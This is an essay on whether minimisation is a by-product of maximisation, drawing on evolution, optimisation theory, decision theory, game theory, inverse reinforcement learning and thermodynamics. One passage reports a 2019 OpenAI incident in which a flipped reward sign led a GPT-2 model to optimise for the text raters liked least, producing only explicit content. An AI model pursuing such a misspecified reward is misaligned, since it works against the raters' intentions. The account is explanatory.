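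*Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) compares four definitions of fitness and argues that each can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection, which would explain why the basic theory of evolution can be stated without mentioning fitness. Matthen and Ariew (2002) distinguish between the everyday concept of fitness, which is the overall competitive advantage an organism gets from its heritable traits, and the quantity biologists use to predict how traits will spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes their conclusion that the predictive quantity is "a measure of evolutionary change not a cause". It adds that philosophers who hold this view must show how the theory can explain anything if its main variable causes nothing. Those who treat fitness as a propensity to leave descendants avoid this problem, since such a propensity can cause an organism to leave them.

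Longer legs and a taste for sugar spread for the same reason, which is that their carriers left more descendants, and a defender of the usual phrasing can reply that this is what people mean when they say that selection optimises for fitness. But a fixed rule need not lead to a maximum, as in rock, paper, scissors. A climber who always takes the steepest way up a hill does not maximise steepness, because the ground is flat at the top. Similarly, selection can remove the differences in fitness that drive it, as at the sickle-cell equilibrium, where both alleles have an average fitness of 9.1. The only candidate for the height of the hill is mean fitness, and selection lowers it in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

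People who think evolution has a target also have to say whose fitness, or which organisms, they mean. In *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, LessWrong user tailcalled points out that humans are only one product of evolution and that bacteria or trees arguably make up more of life. The answer to what evolution was trying to make depends on whether one counts individuals, species or mass. It would be strange for a real goal to depend on such a choice, since the bakery owner's aim of cutting costs does not depend on how somebody else counts the loaves.

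### Local direction

Selection has no general maximum, but its effects are not random. Price's equation gives the direction of change at each moment, since inherited quantities that covary with fitness increase. In a population with one relevant gene and constant survival chances, these steps raise mean fitness towards a peak. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they lead to a population in which everyone defects, but mean fitness falls on the way. In rock, paper, scissors, they lead to no particular end state. Each step has the same kind of cause in all three populations, and none of the populations contains a record of where it is heading.

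The boldest explanation of why so many organisms are well adapted is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls empirical adaptationism. On this view, selection is everywhere, largely free of constraints, and enough to explain why most traits are better than their nearby alternatives. Orzack and Sober warn in *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism* that selection can be an important cause of a trait without being the only important one. For example, if the fittest type carries two different alleles, predicting the population's average requires considering selection, but the fittest type still cannot take over.

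Ecologists usually know little about the genes behind the behaviour they study, so they bet that those genes will not stop selection from producing the best available behaviour. Birch's more modest answer is that this bet is a good way to find hypotheses worth testing, but ecologists who treated the resulting predictions as knowledge would be relying on luck. Birch also suggests working backwards from traits that turn out to be close to the best available. The special conditions for maximising were probably met in the past of such traits, and biologists can look for evidence of those conditions.

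This matters for the side-effect claim when a biologist explains a wolf's sparing use of energy as a by-product of maximising. The explanation requires only that thrifty wolves left more descendants than wasteful ones for long enough, and that no quirk of inheritance stopped the trait from spreading. Selection need not have raised the mean fitness of wolves, and it may not have done so if the thriftier wolves took prey from the rest. The two conditions concern the history of one trait in one species, so a biologist would have to check them again for any other case.

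## Turning a maximum into a minimum: what a change of sign preserves

A biologist might say that wolves use little energy because this leaves them more descendants. That explains a low quantity by a high one, and it needs evidence about wolves. A much shorter argument that minimising always involves maximising needs no evidence, because anything that lowers a number also raises its negative.

### The sign identity

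Suppose x* minimises f over some set of feasible options. Then f(x*) ≤ f(x) for every feasible x. Multiplying both sides by −1 reverses the inequality, so −f(x*) ≥ −f(x) for every feasible x, which means that x* maximises −f. The same steps work backwards, so every point that maximises −f also minimises f. The highest value of −f is −f(x*), and therefore

min f = −max(−f)

The function f(x) = (x − 3)² + 2 has its lowest value, 2, at x = 3, because a square is never negative. Its negative, −f(x) = −(x − 3)² − 2, has its highest value, −2, at the same point. Changing the sign of −2 gives the minimum of f. If a function has no minimum, as with 1/x over the positive numbers, its negative has no maximum.

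A change of sign can preserve the path to the optimum as well as the optimum itself. At x = 5 the slope of f is 4, so stepping against the slope by a tenth of its size leads to 4.6. The slope of −f there is −4, so stepping with the slope by the same fraction also leads to 4.6. Nobody could tell from the sequence of steps whether the process was lowering f or raising −f.

Other transformations also turn minima into maxima. Let h be any function that reverses the order of the values f takes, so that a lower value of f always gives a higher value of h(f). Then f(x*) ≤ f(x) exactly when h(f(x*)) ≥ h(f(x)), so the points that minimise f are the points that maximise h(f). If f is positive, h can be the reciprocal. In the example, 1/f has its maximum of 1/2 at x = 3. But if f takes both positive and negative values, reciprocals may not reverse the order. For example, −1 and 1 are their own reciprocals,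 so their order stays the same.

Unlike a change of sign, taking the reciprocal can greatly change the steps a process takes. At x = 13 the slope of f is 20, and the downhill rule moves x to 11. The slope of 1/f there is about −0.002, so the corresponding uphill rule moves x by only about 0.0002, also towards 3.

### Minimising and maximising the same function

Minimising f is the same task as maximising −f. Maximising f is a different task, and it can be much harder or easier than minimising f.

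Consider x² on the interval from −1 to 2. Its only minimum is at 0, and a process that steps downhill will approach it from anywhere in the interval. Stepping uphill is less reliable because the function has a local maximum at each end, with a value of 1 at x = −1 and 4 at x = 2. A process that starts at −0.5 and steps uphill stops at −1 and never reaches the higher value. Minimising −x² instead does not help, because −x² has local minima at the same two points.

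The function x² is convex, so its local minimum is also its global minimum. A local maximum of a convex function on an interval, however, need not be the global maximum. Between any two points, the curve never rises above the straight line joining them, and that line is highest at one of its ends. No point inside an interval can therefore be higher than both ends, so with one variable it is enough to check the two ends. With more variables, each confined to its own interval, applying the same argument to one variable at a time shows that some corner of the resulting box is a maximum, but a box with 30 variables has over a billion corners.

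In some problems, there is probably no efficient way to find the best corner. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some of the pairs. Give each vertex i a number x_i between −1 and 1, and add up (x_i − x_j)²/4 over all the edges. This sum is convex, and minimising it is trivial because giving every vertex the same number makes it zero. Its maximum can be reached using only the numbers −1 and 1. An edge then adds 1 if its ends differ and 0 if they match, so the task is to split the vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. In a triangle, at most two of the three edges can run between the groups.

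Computer scientists call this problem Maximum Cut. It is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently. A method is efficient if the work it requires grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists doubt that an efficient method for Maximum Cut exists. *On the hardness of approximating minimum vertex cover* (Dinur and Safra, 2005) includes Maximum Cut in a class of problems that are hard even to approximate beyond a certain accuracy.

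Engineers sometimes need to maximise the function they normally minimise. Boyd and Vandenberghe describe a worst-case analysis in which the variables are conditions that the engineer does not control, though an opponent might. Minimising −f then finds the conditions in which f, such as a cost or a risk, is highest. The minus sign lets the engineer write the task in standard form, but it does not make a convex f easier to maximise.

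A method for finding one extreme may also be useless for finding the other. A guide to the ten best restaurants in a city of a thousand helps a diner find an excellent meal, but avoiding those ten is a poor way to find the worst one.

A quantity can also have a minimum but no maximum. The number of misprints in a book cannot fall below zero, so if a draft has 12 misprints and every revision removes at least one, there can be at most 12 revisions. Similarly, any count has a minimum over any non-empty set of options, because only finitely many whole numbers lie between zero and the count for any given option. But if books can be any length, the number of misprints has no maximum. The argument for a minimum depends on whole numbers, since 1/x is above zero for every positive x but has no minimum.

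Changing a quantity's sign swaps its upper and lower limits, so a quantity with a limit at only one end still has just one. The number of misprints cannot fall below zero but has no maximum, so its negative has a maximum and no minimum. If scientists describe more minima than maxima in some field, the reason may simply be that they prefer to write down quantities with a lower limit.

### Exact and approximate solutions

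Adding a constant to a function does not affect which option is best, so changing the function's sign and adding a constant still turns its minima into maxima. Suppose a bakery's orders bring in 100 coins whichever suppliers it uses. Its profit is then 100 minus its costs, so the cheapest combination of suppliers is also the most profitable.

The two descriptions match less well for options that are only nearly the best. If the lowest possible cost is 80 coins, a combination that costs 88 is 10% more expensive than necessary, but it reduces the owner's profit by 40%, from 20 coins to 12.

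This difference has large consequences for two well-known problems about graphs. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them. If a set of vertices is a cover, the vertices left over are independent, because an edge between two of them would have neither end in the cover. Conversely, removing an independent set leaves a cover. In a graph with n vertices, therefore,

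size of largest independent set = n − size of smallest vertex cover

In *Some Inapproximability Results*, Mouatadid (2016) attributes this equation to the mathematician Tibor Gallai. Anyone who finds the smallest cover has also found the largest independent set.

Finding the smallest vertex cover is NP-hard, but a simple rule finds a cover at most twice as large. The rule is to pick any edge with neither end in the cover, add both ends, and repeat until every edge has an end in the cover. No two picked edges share an end, so any cover needs at least one vertex for each picked edge, and the rule adds two.

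In a graph of 100 vertices made up of 50 separate pairs, each joined by an edge, the smallest cover has 50 vertices, one from each pair, and the other 50 form the largest independent set. The rule puts all 100 vertices in the cover, an error of 50. The cover is then twice the smallest size, which is within the rule's guarantee of a factor of two, but the same error leaves the independent set empty.

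This graph is easy to solve in other ways, so the example shows only that the guarantee does not carry over. But approximating the largest independent set really is much harder in general. A single vertex is always an independent set, so it takes no effort to guarantee a set within a factor of n of the largest. *Improved Approximations for Hard Graph Problems using Predictions* (2025) cites Johan Håstad's result that a guarantee of n^(1−δ) is NP-hard for any δ above zero. Even a guarantee of n^0.99, for instance, is out of reach unless every NP-hard problem of this kind has an efficient solution. According to *Approximating Independent Sets Using Additive Combinatorics* (2026), the best efficient method known, due to Uriel Feige, has a guarantee that grows in proportion to

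n(log log n)² / (log n)³

For very large graphs this is better than n, but not by much.

For vertex cover, the simple rule may be close to the best possible. Dinur and Safra proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee a cover within any factor below about 1.36 of the smallest. *Improved Multilayered PCPs and Hypergraph Vertex Cover* (2026) reports that later work raised this limit to the square root of 2, about 1.41. Subhash Khot and Oded Regev showed in 2008 that the limit is 2 if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture as roughly the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is acceptable.

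The conjecture may no longer be open. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical manuscripts written by one of its AI models. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a proof of the conjecture and a separate proof that approximating vertex cover within a factor below two is NP-hard. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that the proof of the conjecture has a certificate in Lean, a computer language for checking proofs, but that apparently no human had yet understood it. If either proof is correct, no efficient method can guarantee a factor below two unless all NP-hard problems of this kind have efficient solutions.

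The conjecture also implies that the trouble with the 100 vertices is not only due to a crude rule. *On Percolation and NP-Hardness* (2015) explains that, if the conjecture is true, it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs whose largest independent set contains nearly half of the vertices from graphs whose largest independent set contains almost none. In both kinds of graph, a cover containing every vertex is at most about twice the size of the smallest cover. So someone could have a nearly optimal guarantee for covers and still not know whether the graph has a large independent set.

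A guarantee stated as a difference would still hold after the change of sign. If a vertex cover has at most five more vertices than the smallest possible cover, the vertices outside it form an independent set at most five smaller than the largest possible. A guarantee stated as a ratio does not carry over, because ratios depend on where zero is, and subtracting the cover's size from the total number of vertices, n, moves zero. Real processes often stop short of the exact optimum, so how well they seem to do can depend on which of two equivalent quantities someone measures.

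### What the side-effect claim can mean

Logically, minimisation without maximisation is impossible, because any system that minimises f also maximises −f, however it works. Maximisation without minimisation is impossible for the same reason. When a population's mean fitness rises, for example, the negative of its mean fitness falls.

This logical reading cannot support the side-effect claim, which says that minimising is a *by-product* of maximising. A by-product is distinct from the process that produces it, but the fall in f and the rise in −f are the same change described in two ways, so neither can produce the other. A sceptic who calls the whole question empty is right about this reading, but the claim has two other readings that are not trivial.

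The explanatory reading concerns how a system works. On this reading, the side-effect claim is that whenever something in nature minimises a quantity f, its mechanism raises another quantity g, and f falls because g rises. Here g cannot be −f, 1/f or anything else that merely reverses the order of f, because that would make the claim trivial again.

One can test the explanatory claim by looking for circumstances in which raising g would no longer lower f. Suppose the bakery's costs are 80 coins and its sales bring in 100. Cheaper flour would cut costs to 70, but worse bread would cut sales to 85, so profit would fall from 20 to 15. An owner who refuses the cheaper flour is pursuing profit, and any earlier saving was probably a by-product, whereas an owner who buys it is cutting costs even though profit falls. If a contract fixed sales, the owner's choices would not show whether the owner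 was pursuing profit or cutting costs, and one would have to find out how the owner made them.

A defender of the explanatory claim has to identify g and show that it provides the explanation. Showing that the mechanism makes no reference to f is not enough. For example, the currents in the two parallel resistors minimise heat without any comparison of amounts of heat, but their mechanism does not obviously involve maximising anything either.

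*The eureka fallacy of optimization* (2025) argues that people look for an optimisation process behind complicated situations because finding one gives them a much stronger sense of understanding than other explanations do. It also discusses spandrels, the roughly triangular spaces beside the curve of an arch, whose name biologists have borrowed for traits that arise as by-products of other traits. A spandrel in a building is a by-product of the shape of the arches, and nobody has to maximise anything for it to appear. So even if a minimum is a by-product, it may not be the by-product of a maximiser.

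On the historical reading, the side-effect claim is that every minimising system in nature exists, or has its present form, because a maximising process produced it. The system's own mechanism need not increase anything. For example, the way the human body keeps the water content of the blood roughly constant can be explained entirely as reducing departures from the usual level. But kidneys evolved, and if selection on kidneys was a maximiser in the relevant sense, the historical claim holds for them.

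A stone that has rolled to the bottom of a hollow is a harder case for the historical claim. Nobody made the stone or the hollow, and neither descends from ancestors that competed to reproduce. A defender would have to show that the processes that formed them, such as erosion, maximise something. The explanatory claim might still hold if a rise in entropy explains why the stone settles.

The two claims also need different evidence. Someone testing the explanatory claim can disturb a system and watch how it responds, whereas the historical claim requires evidence about the system's ancestors or makers. A physiologist could therefore accept that a maximising process produced the kidney and still deny that the kidney maximises anything.

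## Minimising in choice and in games

A gambler may try to minimise losses, a firm its costs and a chess player the opponent's chances. In some such cases, lowering the quantity is a means of maximising something else. In others, the quantity supposedly being maximised is the same one with its sign changed, so those cases do not support the side-effect claim.

### Utility and loss

A utility function gives each outcome a number that reflects how strongly a person prefers it. In the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, people choose between lotteries, which assign a probability p(c) to each outcome c. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare define the utility of a lottery as the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

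U(p) = Σ u(c)p(c)

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms chooses as if maximising a function of this form, whether or not they calculate anything. The person must be able to compare any two lotteries, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C. A small enough change in the probabilities must not reverse a strict preference. If they prefer A to B, they must still prefer A when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery.

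The only changes to the utilities that preserve every preference between lotteries are multiplying them all by a positive number and adding a constant. Suppose someone is indifferent between 4 coins for certain and a fair coin toss that pays 10 coins or nothing. If no coins have a utility of 0 and 10 coins have a utility of 1, then 4 coins must have a utility of 0.5. Multiplying these utilities by 100 and adding 20 gives 20, 120 and 70, which describe the same person. Squaring the original utilities gives 0, 1 and 0.25, which keeps the outcomes in the same order but makes the toss worth 0.5 and the certain coins only 0.25, so the person would no longer be indifferent.

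Multiplying utilities by a negative number reverses every preference, unless one also minimises instead of maximising. Statisticians often do this by working with losses. If the loss from an outcome is 1 minus its utility, the three outcomes above have losses of 1, 0 and 0.5. The expected loss of any lottery is then 1 minus its expected utility, so the lottery with the lowest expected loss also has the highest expected utility.

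### Minimax regret

Minimax regret, a rule proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951, also involves minimising something people would rather avoid, but it can lead to different choices. Regret here is the difference between the best payoff available in a given state of the world and the payoff of the act one chose. Under this rule, one chooses the act whose largest possible regret is smallest, without using the probabilities of the states.

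Suppose there are two possible states. Act A yields 10 in the first and 0 in the second, and act B yields 6 and 3. In the first state, A is best and B falls short by 4. In the second, B is best and A falls short by 3. The largest regret is therefore 3 for A and 4 for B, so A is the choice under the rule.

Now add a third act, C, which pays 0 in the first state and 8 in the second.

| Act | Payoffs in the two states | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
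|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 0 | 3 | 8 |
| B | 6 and 3 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 0 and 8 | not available | 10 |

The rule now picks B, although A and B have not changed and the rule rejects C. The best payoff in the second state has risen from 3 to 8, so someone who chose A would now miss out on 8 in that state. A seller who wanted a customer to buy B could exploit this by offering C as well.

An expected-utility maximiser would never switch from A to B for this reason. If the payoffs are utilities and the states are equally likely, A is worth 5 on average, B 4.5 and C 4, so A is best with or without C. Minimising *expected* regret would give the same answer. The best payoff in each state does not depend on the act chosen, so expected regret is a constant minus expected utility. With C available, the constant is 9 and the expected regrets are 4 for A, 4.5 for B and 5 for C.

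A person who maximises the worst payoff does not switch either. The worst payoffs of A, B and C are 0, 3 and 0, so this person picks B from both menus. The choice between A and B depends on the menu only when a person compares each payoff with the best available and judges each option by its largest shortfall.

Minimax regret still optimises, because on any given menu it minimises the largest regret and so maximises the negative of that quantity. But A's largest regret is 3 on one menu and 8 on the other, so the choices don't follow a single ranking of acts. Novelty search also lacks a single ranking, since a robot's score depends on where other robots have stopped.

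A defender of the rule can say that getting nothing when 8 was available is a worse outcome than getting nothing when only 3 was. This is reasonable for someone who will have to explain the decision afterwards. The objective then depends on both the act and the menu, which restores a fixed ranking but gives up the idea that A is better or worse than B regardless of the menu.

### Cost and profit

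A firm that maximises profit must also minimise the cost of whatever amount it produces. If it could produce the same output more cheaply, its revenue would stay the same and its profit would rise, so it was not maximising profit. This assumes that customers care only about the output. A bakery that switches to cheaper flour, for example, is no longer selling the same product if customers can taste the difference.

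The reverse does not hold. Suppose a public bakery has a quota of 10 batches of bread. With K units of equipment and L units of labour it can produce √(KL) batches, and each unit of either costs 1 coin. To meet the quota, K times L must be 100. Since

(K + L)² = (K − L)² + 4KL = (K − L)² + 400

the cost, K + L, is lowest when K and L are equal. The bakery therefore uses 10 units of each and spends 20 coins. Using 5 units of equipment and 20 of labour would also meet the quota, but would cost 25.

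This calculation doesn't depend on the price of bread, so it would hold even if the bakery gave the bread away. If the bakery sold it, the quota of 10 batches would almost never be the most profitable output. Producing q batches costs at least 2q coins, so at a price of P coins a batch the highest possible profit is (P − 2)q. At a price of 3, making 20 batches could earn twice as much as making 10, and profit could grow without limit as output rose. At a price of 1, the most profitable choice would be to close. An output of 10 is as profitable as any other only at a price of exactly 2, when every output at best breaks even.

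If the bakery has a fixed budget of 50 coins, the amount left over is 50 minus the cost, so minimising the cost also maximises what is left over. Spending 20 leaves 30, and no other way of meeting the quota leaves more. Someone who thinks that all minimising serves some maximising might reply that the bakery is an example of this. But the explanatory reading of the side-effect claim needs a quantity separate from the cost, and the amount left over is only the cost with its sign changed and a constant added.

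The reply becomes a real claim if the manager wants the surplus for something, such as a new oven or a bonus. One could test this by having the ministry pay the bakery's costs plus 10%, so that the surplus rises with cost. Meeting the quota with 10 units of each input would cost 20 coins and leave a surplus of 2, whereas using 4 units of equipment and 25 of labour would cost 29 and leave 2.90. A manager who wants the surplus would then waste labour, unlike one who wants low costs. Both kinds of manager probably exist, so the reply is right about some producers and wrong about others.

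A more general reply is that a manager who dislikes spending still maximises utility, as does anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. But if the manager's utility depends only on cost and falls as cost rises, maximising it is just another description of minimising cost. The defender would do better to ask why the bakery has a quota. Perhaps the ministry chose 10 batches, and told the manager to economise, because this left the most money for hospitals. The manager would then be minimising cost because the ministry was maximising hospital funds, even though the manager maximises nothing beyond this utility.

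### The minimax theorem and duality

In some problems, the minimum of one quantity equals the maximum of another, even though neither quantity is the other with its sign reversed. The best-known example comes from zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose one player chooses a row of the following table, the other chooses a column at the same time, and the column player pays the row player the number of coins shown.

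| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 1 |
| Bottom | 0 | 2 |

The row player can guarantee a payment of at least 1 by always playing Top, but only 0 by always playing Bottom. The column player can limit the payment to 3 by always playing Left, or to 2 by always playing Right. So there is a gap between the row player's best guarantee, 1, and the column player's, 2.

Choosing at random closes the gap between the two players' guarantees. If the row player plays each row half the time, the average payment is 1.5 against both Left (half of 3 plus half of 0) and Right. If the column player plays Left a quarter of the time and Right the rest, the average payment is 1.5 against either row. The row player can therefore guarantee receiving at least 1.5 on average, and the column player can guarantee paying no more than that, so 1.5 is the value of the game.

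Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with two players and finitely many options has such a value. If A is the table of payments, and x and y are the probabilities with which the players choose rows and columns, then

max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy)

On the left, the row player chooses probabilities first and the column player responds, while the right side reverses the order. The theorem shows that a player loses nothing by announcing the best probabilities in advance, as long as the actual choice stays random.

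The minimax theorem is closely related to duality in linear programming, the study of optimisation problems whose objectives and constraints are all linear. Every such problem is paired with another, called its dual. If the original is a minimisation problem, the dual is a maximisation problem with a different objective, variables and constraints. If either problem has an optimal solution, so does the other, and their optimal values are equal.

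The cheapest diet of oats and lentils, which provided 60 grams of protein for 8 coins, is an example. In the dual problem, a seller of pure protein powder wants to earn as much as possible from a customer who needs 60 grams. To compete with oats, the seller can charge at most 1 coin for 5 grams, and to compete with lentils, at most 2 coins for 15 grams. The second limit is stricter, so the highest possible price is 2/15 of a coin per gram, and 60 grams bring in 8 coins.

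The seller's price also proves that no cheaper diet exists. Neither food provides protein for less than 2/15 of a coin per gram, so any diet with 60 grams of protein costs at least 8 coins. The two players' problems in the game are duals in the same way. The row player maximises a guaranteed minimum, and the column player minimises a guaranteed maximum.

Duality does not establish the side-effect claim. It is a better argument for the claim than a change of sign, because the seller's income and the cost of a diet are different quantities. But the seller is imaginary, and the cheapest diet costs 8 coins whether or not anyone sells powder, so a maximum in the dual problem does not show that some process is maximising. Every linear maximisation that has a solution is also paired with a minimisation, so duality gives no reason to call the minimum a by-product of the maximum rather than the reverse.

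### Raising one's own payoff and lowering the opponent's

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's payoff is always the negative of the other's, so raising one's own payoff and lowering the opponent's are the same act. This also holds if the payoffs always add up to some other constant, as when the players divide a fixed prize.

In other games, maximising your own payoff and minimising your opponent's can require different moves. Suppose a bakery can share a delivery van with a rival, which would save each of them 4 coins, or run its own, which would save it 3 coins and the rival nothing. An owner who wants the highest payoff will share. An owner who wants to minimise the rival's payoff will refuse, giving up 1 coin to cost the rival 4. (Biologists call comparable behaviour in animals spite.) An owner who wants to be as far ahead of the rival as possible will also refuse, since refusing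 gives a lead of 3 coins and sharing gives none.

The owner might still be refusing as a means to something else, such as driving the rival out of business and then raising prices, or punishing the rival for an earlier refusal. One test is whether the owner still refuses when the rival is about to retire and no one else will know. If so, the owner probably wants to lower the rival's payoff for its own sake.

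Even some games that are not zero-sum offer no such evidence. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a player more and the other player less, whatever the other player does. A selfish player and a malicious one would therefore both defect, and an observer could not tell them apart from their moves alone.

### Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which researchers try to infer what an agent wants from what it does. They usually look for a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and assume that the agent tries to maximise its reward over time. People systematically depart from that assumption, so researchers might hope to infer people's wants and mistakes together.

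*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that behaviour alone is not enough to infer a person's preferences. The paper describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. A perfectly rational planner turns R into the behaviour that earns the most reward, while a biased planner produces behaviour that earns less. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

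Any reward function at all is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner could be one that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. The most striking case is a change of sign. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function the way p treats its negative. Then

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

so the pair (−p, −R) produces exactly the same behaviour as (p, R).

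Suppose a bakery owner always buys from the cheapest of three suppliers. One explanation is that the rewards for buying from the cheapest, the middle one and the most expensive are 1, 0 and −1, and the owner rationally picks the highest. Another is that the rewards are −1, 0 and 1, and the owner is perfectly anti-rational and always picks the lowest. Under both explanations, if the suppliers change their prices, the owner will still buy from whichever supplier is cheapest.

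This is worse than the usual ambiguity about rewards, because no number of environments would distinguish the rational bakery owner from the anti-rational one. The usual ambiguity arises because some changes to a rational agent's reward function leave its behaviour the same. As with utilities, one can add a constant or multiply by a positive number. One can also add rewards that cancel out, such as a bonus of 5 coins that a courier earns on entering a town and pays back on leaving it. But *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that one can recover a rational agent's rewards up to a constant by observing it in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects.

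Simplicity does not settle the matter, although an owner who wants low costs and pursues them seems a simpler hypothesis than one who wants high costs and always fails. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two minus signs, so the two programs have nearly the same length in any reasonable programming language.

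They found other pairs that are close to the simplest possible. One combines a reward that is always zero with a planner that ignores it. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, much like the function that would make even a rock count as an optimiser. An assistant that accepted the second pair would conclude that people never make mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than these. They argue that a realistic account of human biases must be very detailed, explaining, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and that nobody has found a simple method in thousands of years of trying.

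A critic can object that all this shows only that the accepted explanation is complicated, and that it could still be the simplest. The other pairs include a full description of the person's behaviour, and the shortest way to produce that description might be to start from the person's actual wants and biases. This is a good objection to the conjecture, but it does little to answer the argument from changing the sign. Even if the true pair were the simplest, its negative would be only a few symbols longer, and which of the two was shorter could depend on whether the programming language had a shorter command for finding the highest number or the lowest.

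The difference between the two owners does not matter for predicting what they do, because picking the lowest value of −R is the same as picking the highest value of R. If −R were called a loss function, the supposedly anti-rational owner would be an ordinary one who minimises losses. The difference does matter to someone who wants to help, because an assistant who believed that the owner wanted −R to be high would look for the most expensive flour.

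Many philosophers would rule out the anti-rational owner because they think that tending to bring something about is part of what it means to want it. That principle seems sensible, but it is an assumption about wanting that behaviour cannot confirm. Armstrong and Mindermann call such principles normative assumptions and argue that people must share some of them, since people often agree about what others want and where those others go wrong. Nobody is perfectly anti-rational, and the principle does not settle harder cases, such as whether a person who keeps missing the gym wants to exercise but is weak-willed, or prefers to stay at home. Asking the person helps only if one assumes that people tend to report their wants truthfully.

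Later work has mostly accepted the result and looked for extra information or better assumptions. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a model on examples of behaviour with known rewards, so that it learns to infer rewards from behaviour without a theory of how people plan. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. The method needs new behaviour to come from the same kind of agent as the examples. If all the examples came from rational agents, the model would misread an anti-rational one, so the sign of the inferred reward still depends on whoever labels the examples.

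The alternative is to assume a particular planner, which is risky because the assumption may be wrong. A common choice is a planner that usually picks good actions but makes random errors, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that human data differ observably from data generated under the standard assumptions. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a result that, when actions vary continuously, even tiny errors in the assumed planner can lead to almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Even knowing the planner may not be enough. Many people prefer 10 coins today to 11 tomorrow, but 11 coins in a year and a day to 10 in a year. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), Skalse and Abate prove that, for agents who discount the future in ways like this, behaviour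 generally does not reveal enough about the reward to identify the best course of action.

By one measure of goal-directedness, a system that minimises a quantity is as goal-directed as one that maximises it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system by how much better one can predict its behaviour by supposing that it optimises a given utility function, with some level of skill, than by guessing at random. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because always avoiding it is as unlikely to happen by chance as always reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a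 negative score, but they keep the unsigned measure for simplicity.

In 2019 a programming error produced a system of this kind. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes training a language model with 774 million parameters on people's judgements of its text. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the training favoured text that people would rate as badly as possible. The same error altered a penalty for straying from natural language, but the penalty still worked, so the text remained fluent. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit passages very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep at the time and found out only when the training had finished.

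## Minimisation in physics: energy, action and entropy

A ball comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl, a soap film shrinks, and light takes the quickest route between two points. Physicists describe all three with minimum principles. If the side-effect claim is true, each minimum is a by-product of an increase in some other quantity, and the usual candidate is entropy.

### Counting arrangements

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what one can observe of a system on a large scale. If there are W arrangements and all are equally likely, the entropy is

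S = k ln W

where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. (Kelvins count from absolute zero, so 300 K is about 27 °C.) Because of the logarithm, the entropies of two separate systems add up, whereas their numbers of arrangements multiply.

Suppose two blocks, each with three atoms, share six units of energy, and any atom can hold any whole number of units. There are 28 ways to distribute six units among three atoms, so 28 arrangements have all the energy in the first block. If each block has three units, each can distribute them in 10 ways, which makes 10 × 10 = 100 arrangements. The total for all splits is 462. If energy passes at random between the atoms, an even split is therefore the most common, although with only six atoms uneven splits occur often.

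With 10²³ atoms, a noticeable departure from the even split practically never happens. This is the basis of the second law of thermodynamics, by which the entropy of an isolated system (one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with anything else) practically never falls. The energy spreads out because there are far more arrangements in which it is spread out, not because a force pushes it towards an even split.

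Temperature determines how much entropy a given amount of heat adds. If a body at temperature T is so large that its temperature hardly changes, heat Q adds Q/T to its entropy. Moving 300 joules from a stove at 600 K to a lake at 300 K lowers the stove's entropy by 0.5 J/K and raises the lake's by 1 J/K, so total entropy rises.

### Greatest entropy and least energy

Herbert Callen's thermodynamics textbook gives two principles for finding equilibrium. Both concern the features of a system that are free to vary, such as how two touching blocks share their energy. The entropy maximum principle is that these features settle at the values that maximise entropy for the system's total energy. The energy minimum principle is that they settle at the values that minimise energy for its total entropy. A Physics Forums contributor quotes both in *How can the maximum entropy and minimum energy principles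 be physical?* and complains that Callen never states explicitly when the first one applies.

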